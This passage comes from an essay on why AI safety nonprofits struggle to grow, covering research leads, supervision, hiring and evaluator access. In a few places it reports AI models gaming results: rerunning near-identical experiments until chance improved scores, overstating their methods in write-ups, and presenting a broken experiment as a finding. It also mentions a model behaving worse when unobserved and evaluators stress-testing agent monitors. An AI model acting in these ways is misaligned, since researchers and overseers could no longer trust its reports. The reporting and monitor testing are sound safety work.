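Changing topics may also harm junior researchers more than senior ones. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switch less often than average in the first twelve years of their careers and more often after that. But a young scientist may switch because the first topic was going badly, in which case switching didn't cause the low output.

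Sticking with the same research has drawbacks too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, which took off after the neural network AlexNet did exceptionally well at recognizing images in 2012. Researchers who stuck closely to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact, as measured by citations. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams changed direction more slowly. We now know that deep learning succeeded, but a nonprofit deciding whether to give up on interpretability can't yet know how that research will turn out.

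### When people leave over a disagreement

People also leave firms because they disagree about what to make. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, studied spinoffs, which are companies founded by former employees of a firm in the same industry. In many innovative industries, spinoffs make up at least a fifth of new firms, and they usually do better than other start-ups. Of nine leading spinoffs in the early American car industry, eight began with a disagreement at the parent firm. Ransom Olds, for example, clashed with the businessman who controlled Olds Motor Works over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects. Olds was forced out in 1904 and founded Reo. Two years later, the head of sales and the chief engineer left Olds Motor Works after it withdrew support for a car they had proposed.

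These cases exaggerate how well such departures turn out, because Klepper and Thompson chose leading spinoffs. They also relied partly on accounts from the founders, who have a reason to say that their old bosses missed a good idea.

Klepper and Thompson argue that managers sometimes can't judge an employee's idea well and give it too little weight. The employee leaves to start a new firm if outsiders can judge the idea better and it is good enough to justify the cost. Managers at a safety nonprofit probably misjudge ideas more often, since they have neither sales nor agreed standards to check their judgment against. But outside funders have the same difficulty, so a researcher with an unpopular idea may stay and continue the argument inside the organization.

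METR may have separated from ARC without any disagreement about research. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside ARC, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR describes this as the end of an incubation period and mentions no dispute, though that doesn't rule one out, since organizations seldom announce their quarrels. The two groups did quite different work, which is reason enough to separate. ARC works on theory, while METR's Beth Barnes, in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), described METR's work as mostly testing models, along with studying how they might cause harm and advising on policy.

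METR's separation therefore looks more like specialization than like Ransom Olds's departure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which shows that a team can leave and do well. But its success is little evidence of whether ARC could have kept both teams and grown just as much.

### Many organizations, or one with several bets

If people disagree about what research to do, funders could pay for more organizations instead of larger ones. Hobbhahn (2023) argued for this in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, soon after starting the evaluator Apollo Research, and admitted to being biased. Hobbhahn thought that joining an existing organization normally makes more sense than starting one, but that safety organizations were turning away too many people who could contribute.

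Hobbhahn guessed, without a solid method, that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The lower figure includes only those who could contribute within a month, and the higher one includes people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

Hobbhahn thought that a handful of existing organizations could expand the field tenfold in about four years, which means growing 78% a year. Doing it in two years would mean more than tripling every year, and Hobbhahn thought that would probably take new organizations. Hobbhahn estimated that between 100 and 500 people were working full-time on alignment. If the number was 300, and Abramovitch's estimate of 1,400 safety workers in 2026 is right, the field has grown by about two-thirds a year, somewhat less than 78%. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not count the same kinds of worker.

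The case for new organizations also depends on failures costing little. Hobbhahn suggested funding groups of up to five people for about a year at $100,000 to $300,000 per person, or at most $1.5 million per group. If a group failed, its members could take what they had learned to another organization.

Critics replied that the field was short of good research programs and of people who could lead them. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. This would let the group start without choosing its own direction. But it would also weaken one of the main reasons to have more organizations, because a group that extends someone else's program doesn't add a new research direction.

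A single organization can pursue several research directions at once, as Resolution does. Suppose each of the three leads at the twelve-person nonprofit pursues a different direction, and each has a 30% chance of being dropped every year. The chance that at least one lasts three years is 1 − (1 − 0.343)³, or 72%, compared with 34% for a single direction.

Three separate organizations would together have the same 72% chance. But if one of them dropped its research direction, its staff would have to persuade a funder to back a new idea or find other jobs. In a single organization, they could join another project with colleagues who already know them. The single twelve-person organization in the example also needs only two operations staff, whereas three organizations of four would need at least three, leaving at most nine people for research instead of ten.

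The 72% figure is calculated as if the three projects succeed or fail independently, but leads who chose one another because they think alike may well be wrong about the same things. Dividing the money among the projects could also start the kind of dispute that drove people out of Olds Motor Works. Separate organizations avoid sharing a budget, but they may still depend on the same funder.

A single organization is probably better as long as its leads respect one another's work enough to share a budget. Starting a new one makes more sense when someone has a different idea, can lead the work and has found a funder who understands it. Few people are likely to meet all three conditions, so new organizations may appear more slowly than Hobbhahn hoped.

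### Where an agreed test exists

Start-ups also change course as they search for a product, and their staff then have to relearn things, so an unsettled direction causes problems for firms as well as nonprofits. Firms differ from nonprofits mainly in how the search ends. After Ransom Olds left, Olds Motor Works stopped being a leading carmaker, and General Motors bought it in 1908. Customers had given the people who stayed good reason to think they had been wrong.

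Research can have a similar test without customers. AlexNet persuaded skeptics of neural networks because it sharply reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of images on which researchers could compare their methods. The leading conferences moved toward deep learning over the following years. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on a test like this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team belongs to one of the largest companies in the world and still had to settle its direction by argument, so becoming a firm would not by itself solve the problem for a nonprofit.

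Some safety nonprofits, especially the evaluators, already have agreed tasks. In December 2023, METR offered a bounty for tasks to test AI agents and asked outsiders for ideas, detailed specifications and working versions. It could give outsiders this work because it could describe what it wanted. In 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. A manager who knows how long such a job takes can estimate how many more the organization could do with ten extra people.

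Even an evaluator's task can become less settled as AI improves. Barnes said in 2024 that METR was mostly testing what models could do, but might later have to test whether a model's goals are safe, or whether safeguards would hold if its goals were unsafe. By 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. That July, METR was still setting out which questions an outside investigation of a misaligned AI agent should answer. An evaluator that hires many people to run today's tests may have to retrain them within a year or two.

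## Dependence on a few research leads

When a research nonprofit changes direction, a research lead usually chooses the new one. The lead also judges whether the work is going well and supervises the people doing it. The twelve-person nonprofit has three leads, so even with plenty of money and complete agreement about what to study, it could not usefully employ more researchers than those three can supervise.

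### What a lead supplies

A research lead has to judge whether work is worth pursuing, with much less help than a manager at a shoe company gets. The shoe manager seldom has to decide whether the company should make shoes, and customers send back shoes that fall apart. Suppose a junior researcher finds that an AI model behaves worse when the prompt says nobody is watching. The lead has to work out whether this is a discovery, a bug in the code or a true result that is no use to anyone, and then decide whether it deserves another three months of work.

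Firms need people with this kind of judgment too. The founder of a start-up chooses what to make, and the head of a drug company's laboratory chooses which diseases to work on. But a firm with a product that sells can open ten more shops under managers who had no part in designing the product. A nonprofit's next research project is usually more like a new product, so it needs someone with that judgment again.

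MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, calls this judgment "research taste". Someone who has it can spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS considers it perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill in technical safety research.

Employers will pay a lot for the ability to lead research. In autumn 2026, Resolution's job advertisement for philosophers, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, offered $236,000 or $346,000 a year to people who can reliably complete a well-defined project. Someone who could lead a larger, vaguer area would probably start at $451,000, and the scale went up to $930,000.

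### The supervision ceiling

The number of leads sets a ceiling on the number of researchers:

supervision ceiling = leads × researchers each lead can supervise

Suppose each lead at the twelve-person nonprofit has 20 hours a week for supervision and each researcher needs five of them. Each lead can then supervise four researchers, so the three leads can supervise 12. The nonprofit already has seven researchers, so it can add only five, for a total staff of 17, whatever the size of its grant. The $20 million grant in the earlier example could pay for a staff of 25, but the additional eight researchers would have nobody to choose their problems or check their results.

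The time it takes to absorb newcomers limits how fast an organization can grow, and the organization can get past that limit by waiting. Waiting does not raise the supervision ceiling, which limits the organization's size, unless some of its researchers become leads in the meantime. If the nonprofit hires ten people a year, which is as many as its experienced staff can teach, it will reach that ceiling in six months.

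The figure of four researchers per lead is an assumption. If each lead can supervise only three, the nonprofit has room for two more researchers instead of five, and if each can supervise six, it has room for eleven. The people MATS interviewed agreed that quality suffers when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, but MATS gives no number. Four is at least plausible, since in Gallup's survey nearly half of the managers who spend much of their time on their own work supervise fewer than five people.

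Growing to the ceiling also makes the nonprofit more fragile. With seven researchers, it can lose a lead and still supervise everyone, because the other two leads can supervise eight. With 12 researchers, losing one lead leaves four without a supervisor. If each lead has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one of the three leaves is 39% in one year and 62% over two. A board that wanted everyone to still have a supervisor if one lead left would stop at eight researchers, hiring one more instead of five.

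The other leads could supervise six people each for a while. But the four researchers have lost the person who supervised them and chose their research problem, and the remaining leads may not think the problem is worth much. By contrast, a shoe company that loses a regional manager still has the same products to sell.

### Hiring leads or growing them

The nonprofit can raise the ceiling by hiring people who can already lead, each of whom makes room for four more researchers. It can also train its own leads, which takes longer. If one in four researchers became a lead after four years, the 12 researchers would produce three new leads at the end of that time. The table compares this with hiring one trained lead a year, assuming nobody leaves.

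| | Ceiling if it hires one lead a year | Ceiling if it trains its own |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 researchers | 12 researchers |
| After 1 year | 16 | 12 |
| After 2 years | 20 | 12 |
| After 3 years | 24 | 12 |
| After 4 years | 28 | 24 |

If the nonprofit can hire leads, it will soon be short of money again. After two years it would have 27 people (five leads, 20 researchers and two operations staff), but the grant pays for only 25. If it has to train leads, the ceiling keeps its staff at 17 for four years.

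If 15% of research leads leave each year, about half of the original three will have left after four years. One in eight researchers would have to become a lead just to replace them. Some of the best candidates may prefer to start their own organizations. MATS reports that 10% of participants in its program before 2025 have founded a safety organization.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests another reason why too few people may become leaders. In most companies, people compete for leadership roles because they bring more money and status. In AI safety, running an organization often offers little that a technical researcher doesn't already have, and it adds risk and responsibility. This is plausible, but the review found no systematic data on whether the field is short of leaders.

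Like a merger, hiring a lead from another safety nonprofit does not raise the limit for the whole field. If the other group is also at its limit, the twelve-person nonprofit gains room for four researchers and the other group has four without a supervisor. Recruiting an experienced scientist from a university or an AI company raises the field's limit, though someone new to the field needs time to learn it.

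Training alone would probably not produce leads fast enough to keep up with the field's growth. Under the assumptions above, the number of leads doubles every four years, or grows by about 19% a year. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the number of people in AI safety has grown by about two-thirds a year. If both rates continued, the average number of people per lead would rise from four to nearly eight within two years.

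The nonprofit could also divide up the lead's job. A research manager can run the weekly meetings, comment on drafts and notice when a project has stalled, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a person needn't be a great researcher to do this well. If a manager took over two of the five hours a week that each researcher needs, the three leads could look after 20 researchers instead of 12, and the manager would work a 40-hour week. One research manager would therefore make room for eight more researchers, twice as many as another lead would. This estimate leaves out the time leads and managers spend keeping each other informed. Good research managers also seem to be particularly hard to find, and somebody still has to choose the problems.

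### Hiring people one already knows

The best evidence that real organizations reach this ceiling comes from interviews John Teichman of MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Technical organizations complained most about a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, even where there was money to hire. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organizations had no capacity to develop them.

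These are impressions from conversations, not measurements. MATS chose whom to interview based on its own view of the field, and it has an interest in what happens to juniors because it trains them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on material from MATS, so it adds less support than a separate study would. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that the institute found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. The institute doesn't depend on foundation grants, so if it has the same trouble, the shortage probably has more to do with how young the field is than with how nonprofits are funded.

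There were exceptions. A few larger organizations had people with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules. AI companies also use their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, to fill many of the jobs that put safety research into their products. Penrose would have recognized this advantage, but a nonprofit with seven researchers has hardly anyone to promote.

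Organizations short of supervisors look for people who need very little supervision. According to MATS, they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know. They give much less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references hardly count because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

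A hypothetical example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose one applicant in ten can work with little supervision. If an interview process accepts 80% of these suitable applicants and 20% of the others, only 31% of the people it accepts will be suitable. If a trusted colleague recommends 80% of the suitable applicants and only 5% of the others, 64% of the people recommended will be suitable. Out of five hires, the nonprofit would then get about three independent researchers instead of one or two. An unsuitable hire takes up one of only 12 places and may need more than five hours of supervision a week.

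The drawback is that a nonprofit considers only people whom its leads, or their friends, have met. Three leads have worked closely with a limited number of researchers, and most of those already have jobs. So the nonprofit may run out of candidates before it fills its places, even when hundreds of people apply. Hiring this way also favors applicants who live near the existing organizations.

Fellowships enlarge the pool by letting more people work with someone whose recommendation employers trust. MATS's interviewees disagreed about how long it takes to assess a fellow. Some said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for assessment, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Both kinds of trial need mentors, most of whom are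 the senior people the organizations are short of. A less demanding suggestion was for every mentor to write a structured evaluation at the end of a fellowship, covering qualities such as independence and research taste, so that other employers could use what the mentor had learned.

### Resolution

Resolution, founded in 2026, is the largest attempt so far to get around the shortage by starting with experienced people. Three of the seven people on its founding team, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the alignment team at the AI Security Institute, which had run a £30 million program of research grants. The other four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to do this work. The organization launched as Sequent, with its main office in Berkeley and other researchers working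 remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

In its launch announcement, Resolution said it was aiming for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Coefficient Giving alone granted it $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

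Money is therefore unlikely to limit Resolution's staff numbers, at least at first. If it employs 60 people at an average salary of $400,000, their salaries would cost $24 million a year, and the unconditional part of the grant could cover them for four and a half years. The money won't last that long, because Resolution intends to spend heavily on computing. But part of the grant depends on hiring success, which suggests that Coefficient also saw finding the people as the uncertain part. Developing a research lead takes longer than the six weeks in which a funder can approve $160 million.

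Resolution plans to have a handful of research directors, who will report to Irving and each have a lot of freedom over research direction, hiring and team culture. The areas it started with include learning theory, agent foundations and methods of using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, but Resolution says the final list will depend on which directors join. When it advertised for philosophers, the philosophy team's agenda was still under development, and Resolution expected early hires to help shape it. Resolution looks for people first and accepts the research directions they bring, whereas a firm more often decides to enter a market and then looks for somebody to manage the business.

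Resolution does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Even the lowest salary level in its advertisement is for people who can run a project by themselves. The reason is the limit on how many people its directors can supervise. If it has five directors who can each supervise four inexperienced researchers, it can take on 20, well short of its target. The same directors could supervise 80 experienced researchers if each needed only a quarter as much attention.

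This is sensible for one organization, but somebody has to train the people it will want to hire in 2030. Resolution's founders conceded that their recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. They wrote that this shortage already makes it hard for funders to spend money, and that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations. They asked for ideas, such as positions like university postdocs for young researchers with their own agendas, and hope to work with other organizations that focus on training.

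Resolution may bring more research leads into the field by attracting people from outside it. Irving wants mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are good at finding the right definitions, and thinks they could make progress quickly because so little has been tried. Resolution can pay them well above normal nonprofit rates, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. If most of its directors come from universities, the field will gain leads, but if they come from other safety groups, as the founders did, much of Resolution's growth will be offset by lost growth at those groups. It is too early to know which will happen.

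### When a key person dies or leaves

Economists have studied sudden deaths to learn how much an organization depends on one person. Resignations are harder to interpret because people often leave places that are already in trouble. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. It fell most for those who worked on ideas similar to the star's, while working in the same place made less difference. Losing the star's ideas therefore seems to have mattered more than losing a nearby colleague's everyday help.

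A loss of 5% to 8% is modest, but many of these co-authors had their own laboratories and grants and could choose their own problems. Four junior researchers at a small nonprofit can't easily work that independently after their lead leaves, so they would probably lose a good deal more.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 such stars after their deaths. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields, but other scientists, including many newcomers, published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A field can therefore benefit from losing a dominant figure, but a nonprofit built around that figure would gain little, since the new ideas come mostly from people who work elsewhere.

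Firms depend on individuals as well. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), studied Norwegian companies after the deaths of more than 500 founders. On average, the companies ended up with about 60% lower sales and about 17% fewer employees than similar firms whose founders had lived. The effect lasted for years, appeared in both very young and maturing firms, and was stronger when the founder was highly educated.

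The 60% and the 5% to 8% aren't directly comparable, because the first measures a company's sales and the second measures the publications of scientists who mostly worked elsewhere. Still, the Norwegian study is a strong objection to treating dependence on a few people as special to nonprofits. A safety nonprofit with three leads is probably about as vulnerable as a young company run by its founder. It is much more vulnerable than Hercules Powder was when Penrose studied it, because Hercules had layers of salaried managers who could replace one another. The theories fit badly here mostly because they describe large, established firms. A nonprofit may stay dependent on a few people for longer, though, if every new line of research needs its own lead, while a company can sell its founder's product long after it stops needing the founder's ideas.

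A research lead who resigns, unlike one who dies, can take colleagues along. When Irving left the AI Security Institute for family reasons, two members of its alignment team joined him in founding Resolution, and more were due to follow. A nonprofit could lose a lead, the lead's four researchers and their funder's interest in the same month.

The damage may also be hard to see from outside. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that when an organization can't replace a leader, one of its researchers may take over out of duty. The post is then filled, but the organization has one fewer researcher, and the new leader may be a poor manager.

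### Whether AI tools raise or lower the ceiling

AI systems now do much of the programming and data analysis that junior researchers used to do. This may not ease the shortage of leads, even if each lead supervises fewer people. Leads still have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results, and there are now many more results to assess.

The example shows how this could go either way. Suppose a lead spends half of the five hours a week given to each researcher on checking results, and AI tools then let every researcher produce twice as many results. The table shows how many researchers the three leads can supervise in their 60 hours a week, and how much research those researchers produce, measured in multiples of what one researcher produces without AI.

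| | Researchers | Research produced |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI tools | 12 | 12 |
| With AI, each result takes half as long to check | 12 | 24 |
| With AI, each result takes as long as before | 8 | 16 |
| With AI, each result takes twice as long | 4 | 8 |

In the third case, the nonprofit can do a third more research, but with fewer people. It already has seven researchers, so it could usefully hire only one more. In the last case, AI makes everything worse because the leads spend most of their time finding mistakes. The effect of AI therefore depends heavily on how trustworthy the results are.

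The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique did better than Fable 5's but achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement once the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful their methods were, so the researchers had to check everything.

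That was one task, and the models have already been replaced. Epoch has since tested newer ones on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models. A good lead would catch the error, but only by looking at how the experiment had been set up.

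The November round had a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI usually gets it right the first time.

The employers MATS interviewed had noticed the same division of labor. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they could recognize badly designed code and tell the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the AI's code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste. MATS Research did not check how accurate the forecasts in its 2024 report had been, so these expectations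 are only informed guesses.

Resolution's whole plan assumes that a few people with good judgment can direct a large amount of automated research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people would invent definitions and ways of modelling a problem, while AI systems would produce conjectures and prove them or find counterexamples. AI systems are already very good at their part. Theory suits the plan better than most research because a computer can check a proof, so the leads don't have to. They still have to judge whether the theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems.

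Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that researchers now learn to do it through long experience and intensive mentoring. They say that AI systems are not yet as good at this as the best people, and that mistakes of taste can be very hard to catch. They are not confident that automation will work in time. They hope to catch more errors by testing theories and experiments against each other.

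Researchers have usually acquired judgment by doing the junior work that AI is taking over. If organizations stop hiring people for that work, fewer people will learn to lead research, and the ceiling in the earlier table will not rise after four years. Whether that matters depends on how fast AI improves. Irving thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) is most likely within two or three years. In that case, anyone who starts training now will finish too late. But he accepts that it could take ten years, and then a nonprofit that takes on no juniors would spend most of the decade competing for the leads who already exist.

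## Coordination, layers of management and demand

If the twelve-person nonprofit fills every place its three leads can supervise, it will have 15 research staff (three leads and 12 researchers) and its two operations staff. A growing firm may eventually struggle to communicate internally, need more layers of managers or run out of customers. A research nonprofit may reach these limits later, because research often divides into separate projects and an unsolved problem leaves plenty to do.

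### One team of fifteen or three teams of five

If the 15 research staff work as one team, they form 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 pairs. If each lead instead runs a separate group with four researchers, each group has 10 pairs. The three leads also have to keep in touch with one another, which adds three pairs, for a total of 33.

Suppose each pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week. In the single team, everyone spends three and a half hours a week on these conversations. In the separate groups, a researcher spends one hour and a lead spends an hour and a half. The table extends the example to larger organizations.

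| Research staff | Pairs in one team | Pairs in groups of five | Hours a week for each person in one team | Hours a week for each lead in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 33 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 435 | 75 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 186 | 14.75 | 3.75 |

A researcher in a group of five spends one hour a week on coordination, however many groups there are. Group leads spend more time on it as groups are added, but with 60 research staff, each lead spends only slightly more time than each person does in a single team of 15.

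Evidence from British biology suggests that the need to communicate does little to reduce output in groups of this size. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) compared the size and publications of 398 life science groups, which averaged about seven people, including the head. A straight line fitted the data well. The head accounted for about 10 papers in five years, and each extra member added about two, in large groups as in small ones. A group twice as large published only about 48% more papers, but larger groups published less per person because they still had only one head, rather than because they coordinated poorly.

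By this estimate, 15 people under one head would publish about 37 papers in five years, and three groups of five would publish 53. The whole difference comes from having three heads instead of one. The nonprofit has three leads whether or not it splits up, so it shouldn't expect a similar gain. The sample includes only about 14% of the heads the researchers contacted. Members of a biology group also often have their own projects, so people who all share one project may do worse than this estimate suggests.

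Programmers often do share one project. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022) examines 201 open-source projects on GitHub and finds that doubling a team goes with 22% to 30% less output per person, though the larger team still produces 40% to 56% more in total. People also produce much less where they more often have to change someone else's code.

Even in software, it is unclear whether 15 people are too many. Two research teams at ETH Zurich studied GitHub data. One found that output per person rose with team size in most projects, and the other found that it fell in every project. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, repeated both analyses and found that the choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement. Differences in method seemed to explain more. For example, one team had apparently discarded estimates close to zero. Gut and Goldman also describe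 an analysis that found slight gains from size in teams of fewer than 20 people and losses in larger ones.

### Work that is hard to divide

Separate groups lose some of their advantage if they use the same software. Suppose two researchers in each of the three groups regularly change one shared program. Those six people form 12 pairs across the groups, which raises the total from 33 to 45. If all 15 change the program, they have to coordinate like a single team again.

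Large experiments cause the same difficulty. If 15 people want to study different things in one training run, they have to agree beforehand on the data, the model and what to record, because the nonprofit may not be able to afford a second run. People working on separate proofs can make most decisions alone.

Security rules also have to cover everyone, since an attacker needs only one careless group. A nonprofit with three independent groups therefore needs common security rules, even if each group chooses its own research problem. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents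 as near misses and invested more in security.

### Managers for the research leads

Once an organization has more group leads than its director can look after, it needs managers in between. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) explains that hierarchies form because people in a large group have too many others to keep up with. It cites evidence that groups benefit from growing until they have at least 30 to 50 people. That range appears to come from one side of the GitHub dispute, so it is a poor guide to when a nonprofit needs another layer of management.

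How large an organization can grow before it needs another layer of management depends on how much time each lead needs from the director. Suppose the director has 30 hours a week to manage leads, and each lead manages four researchers. If the groups rely on one another's work, each lead might need five hours, so the director can manage six leads and the organization can reach 31 people, including the director but not operations staff. If the leads choose their own projects and need only two hours each, the director can manage 15 leads and the organization can reach 76 people.

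Many manufacturers are closer to the first case, because their designers, factory workers and sales staff all deal with the same product. Resolution plans to give its research directors a lot of freedom, so it might reach its target of 40 to 80 staff without adding a layer of management between the directors and Irving.

This freedom has drawbacks. A director who spends two hours a week with each lead may be slow to notice that a project has failed. The groups may also duplicate work. If three groups each spend four months of a researcher's time on similar software, that takes a year of work in total, while a shared program might have taken six months. When a lead leaves, the others may know too little about that group's research to take over.

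Independent groups also gain less from belonging to the same organization. Resolution's founders hope their researchers will exchange ideas, but doing so across groups brings back some of the conversations that separate groups avoid.

Some studies suggest that scientists do more original work in flat teams, where more members help lead the research. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) estimated the degree of hierarchy in the teams behind more than 16 million papers. Papers from more hierarchical teams were less novel. They attracted more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. People at the top of these teams published more, and people below them published less. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which covers 7.7 million teams, also links flat structure with greater impact. It cites earlier work suggesting that hierarchy can help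 when tasks are stable and predictable, as some established tests of AI models are.

But a research team with few layers of management can still be hierarchical. This is true of a team whose lead chooses the problem and gives tasks to four researchers, even if nobody manages the lead.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure original work. An influential 2019 study in *Nature* concluded that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop existing ideas. Its index gives a paper a high score if later papers cite it without citing the older work it builds on. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that small teams' advantage comes largely from how the index works. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) replies that a proposed replacement for the index counts some developments as disruptions. It finds that large teams still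 do more developmental work after accounting for the length of papers' reference lists.

Wu worked on both the 2019 study and the study of flat teams, which also covers disruption, so a flaw in the index could weaken both. The dispute also gives the nonprofit little reason to stay small, because it concerns the number of authors on a paper, and a large organization can still write papers in small teams.

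### Running out of customers or useful work

A shoe company that already supplies everyone in a town can't sell many more shoes there by hiring more people. To grow, it has to find another town or another product. A nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems isn't limited by a fixed number of buyers. If it hired ten more researchers, there would still be problems left to study, and their results may raise new questions.

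Grant-funded nonprofits can still run out of work worth its cost. Suppose a nonprofit starts with its best project, and each later project is worth 10% less than the one before. The tenth is worth 39% as much as the first. Without sales to reveal the decline, the nonprofit may keep hiring after a new researcher's work is worth less than the salary.

Evaluators have something closer to customers, and METR seems to have more work than it can do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger. She said it could raise the money but couldn't find enough people, although it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A Chinese account of the story, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that METR had 35 staff in August and that governments, companies and religious groups had asked it for help.

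Barnes was trying to recruit, so had a reason to emphasize how much work there was. Requests are also weak evidence of demand if the people making them don't have to pay the full cost. An evaluator can't simply charge the AI companies, because it would lose its independence if it relied on their money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among its requirements that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. METR could therefore have far more work than it can handle and still need donors to pay for more staff.

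### Permission from AI companies

An evaluator also needs the AI companies' permission to do some of its most useful work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace. If METR doubled its staff to 70, Anthropic wouldn't have to give more of them access.

Confidentiality could also make it harder for the rest of METR to help. METR's 35 staff form 595 pairs of colleagues. If the six were not allowed to discuss what they saw with the other 29, 174 of those pairs could not talk about it. A firm doing confidential work for a client has the same problem, but it can usually charge the client for the extra staff.

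*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and only days to test it. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving evaluators more access creates security risks and takes up company staff time, since employees have to set up the safeguards and deal with the evaluators. Evaluators' growth therefore depends partly on how much time employees at AI companies can spare. Charnock and colleagues think companies could reduce the burden by following common standards and appointing one person to manage each evaluation.

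Short deadlines can increase the number of staff an evaluator needs. Suppose an evaluation takes 60 person-days. If the AI company allows 20 working days, three people can do it. If it allows five, the evaluator needs 12 people, and the number of pairs who may need to coordinate rises from three to 66. The evaluator must then either find other work for the nine extra people between evaluations or ask them to leave their own research each time a company has a new model.

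Companies may also control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement that covered sensitive information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. In November, METR freely stated its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. With ten more people, METR might have gathered more evidence and reached better conclusions, but the public might not have seen much of that evidence.

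Nonprofits that work on theory don't need this kind of access, and anyone can test a model after its release, though Charnock and colleagues warn that a released model's safeguards can hide what it can do. For evaluators that want to test models before release, demand may limit growth earlier than it does for most firms, because only a few companies have the models. A car-parts maker with four possible buyers is in a similar position. New laws could raise the limit by requiring companies to admit more evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies already calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify how much access that means.

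### Operations staff

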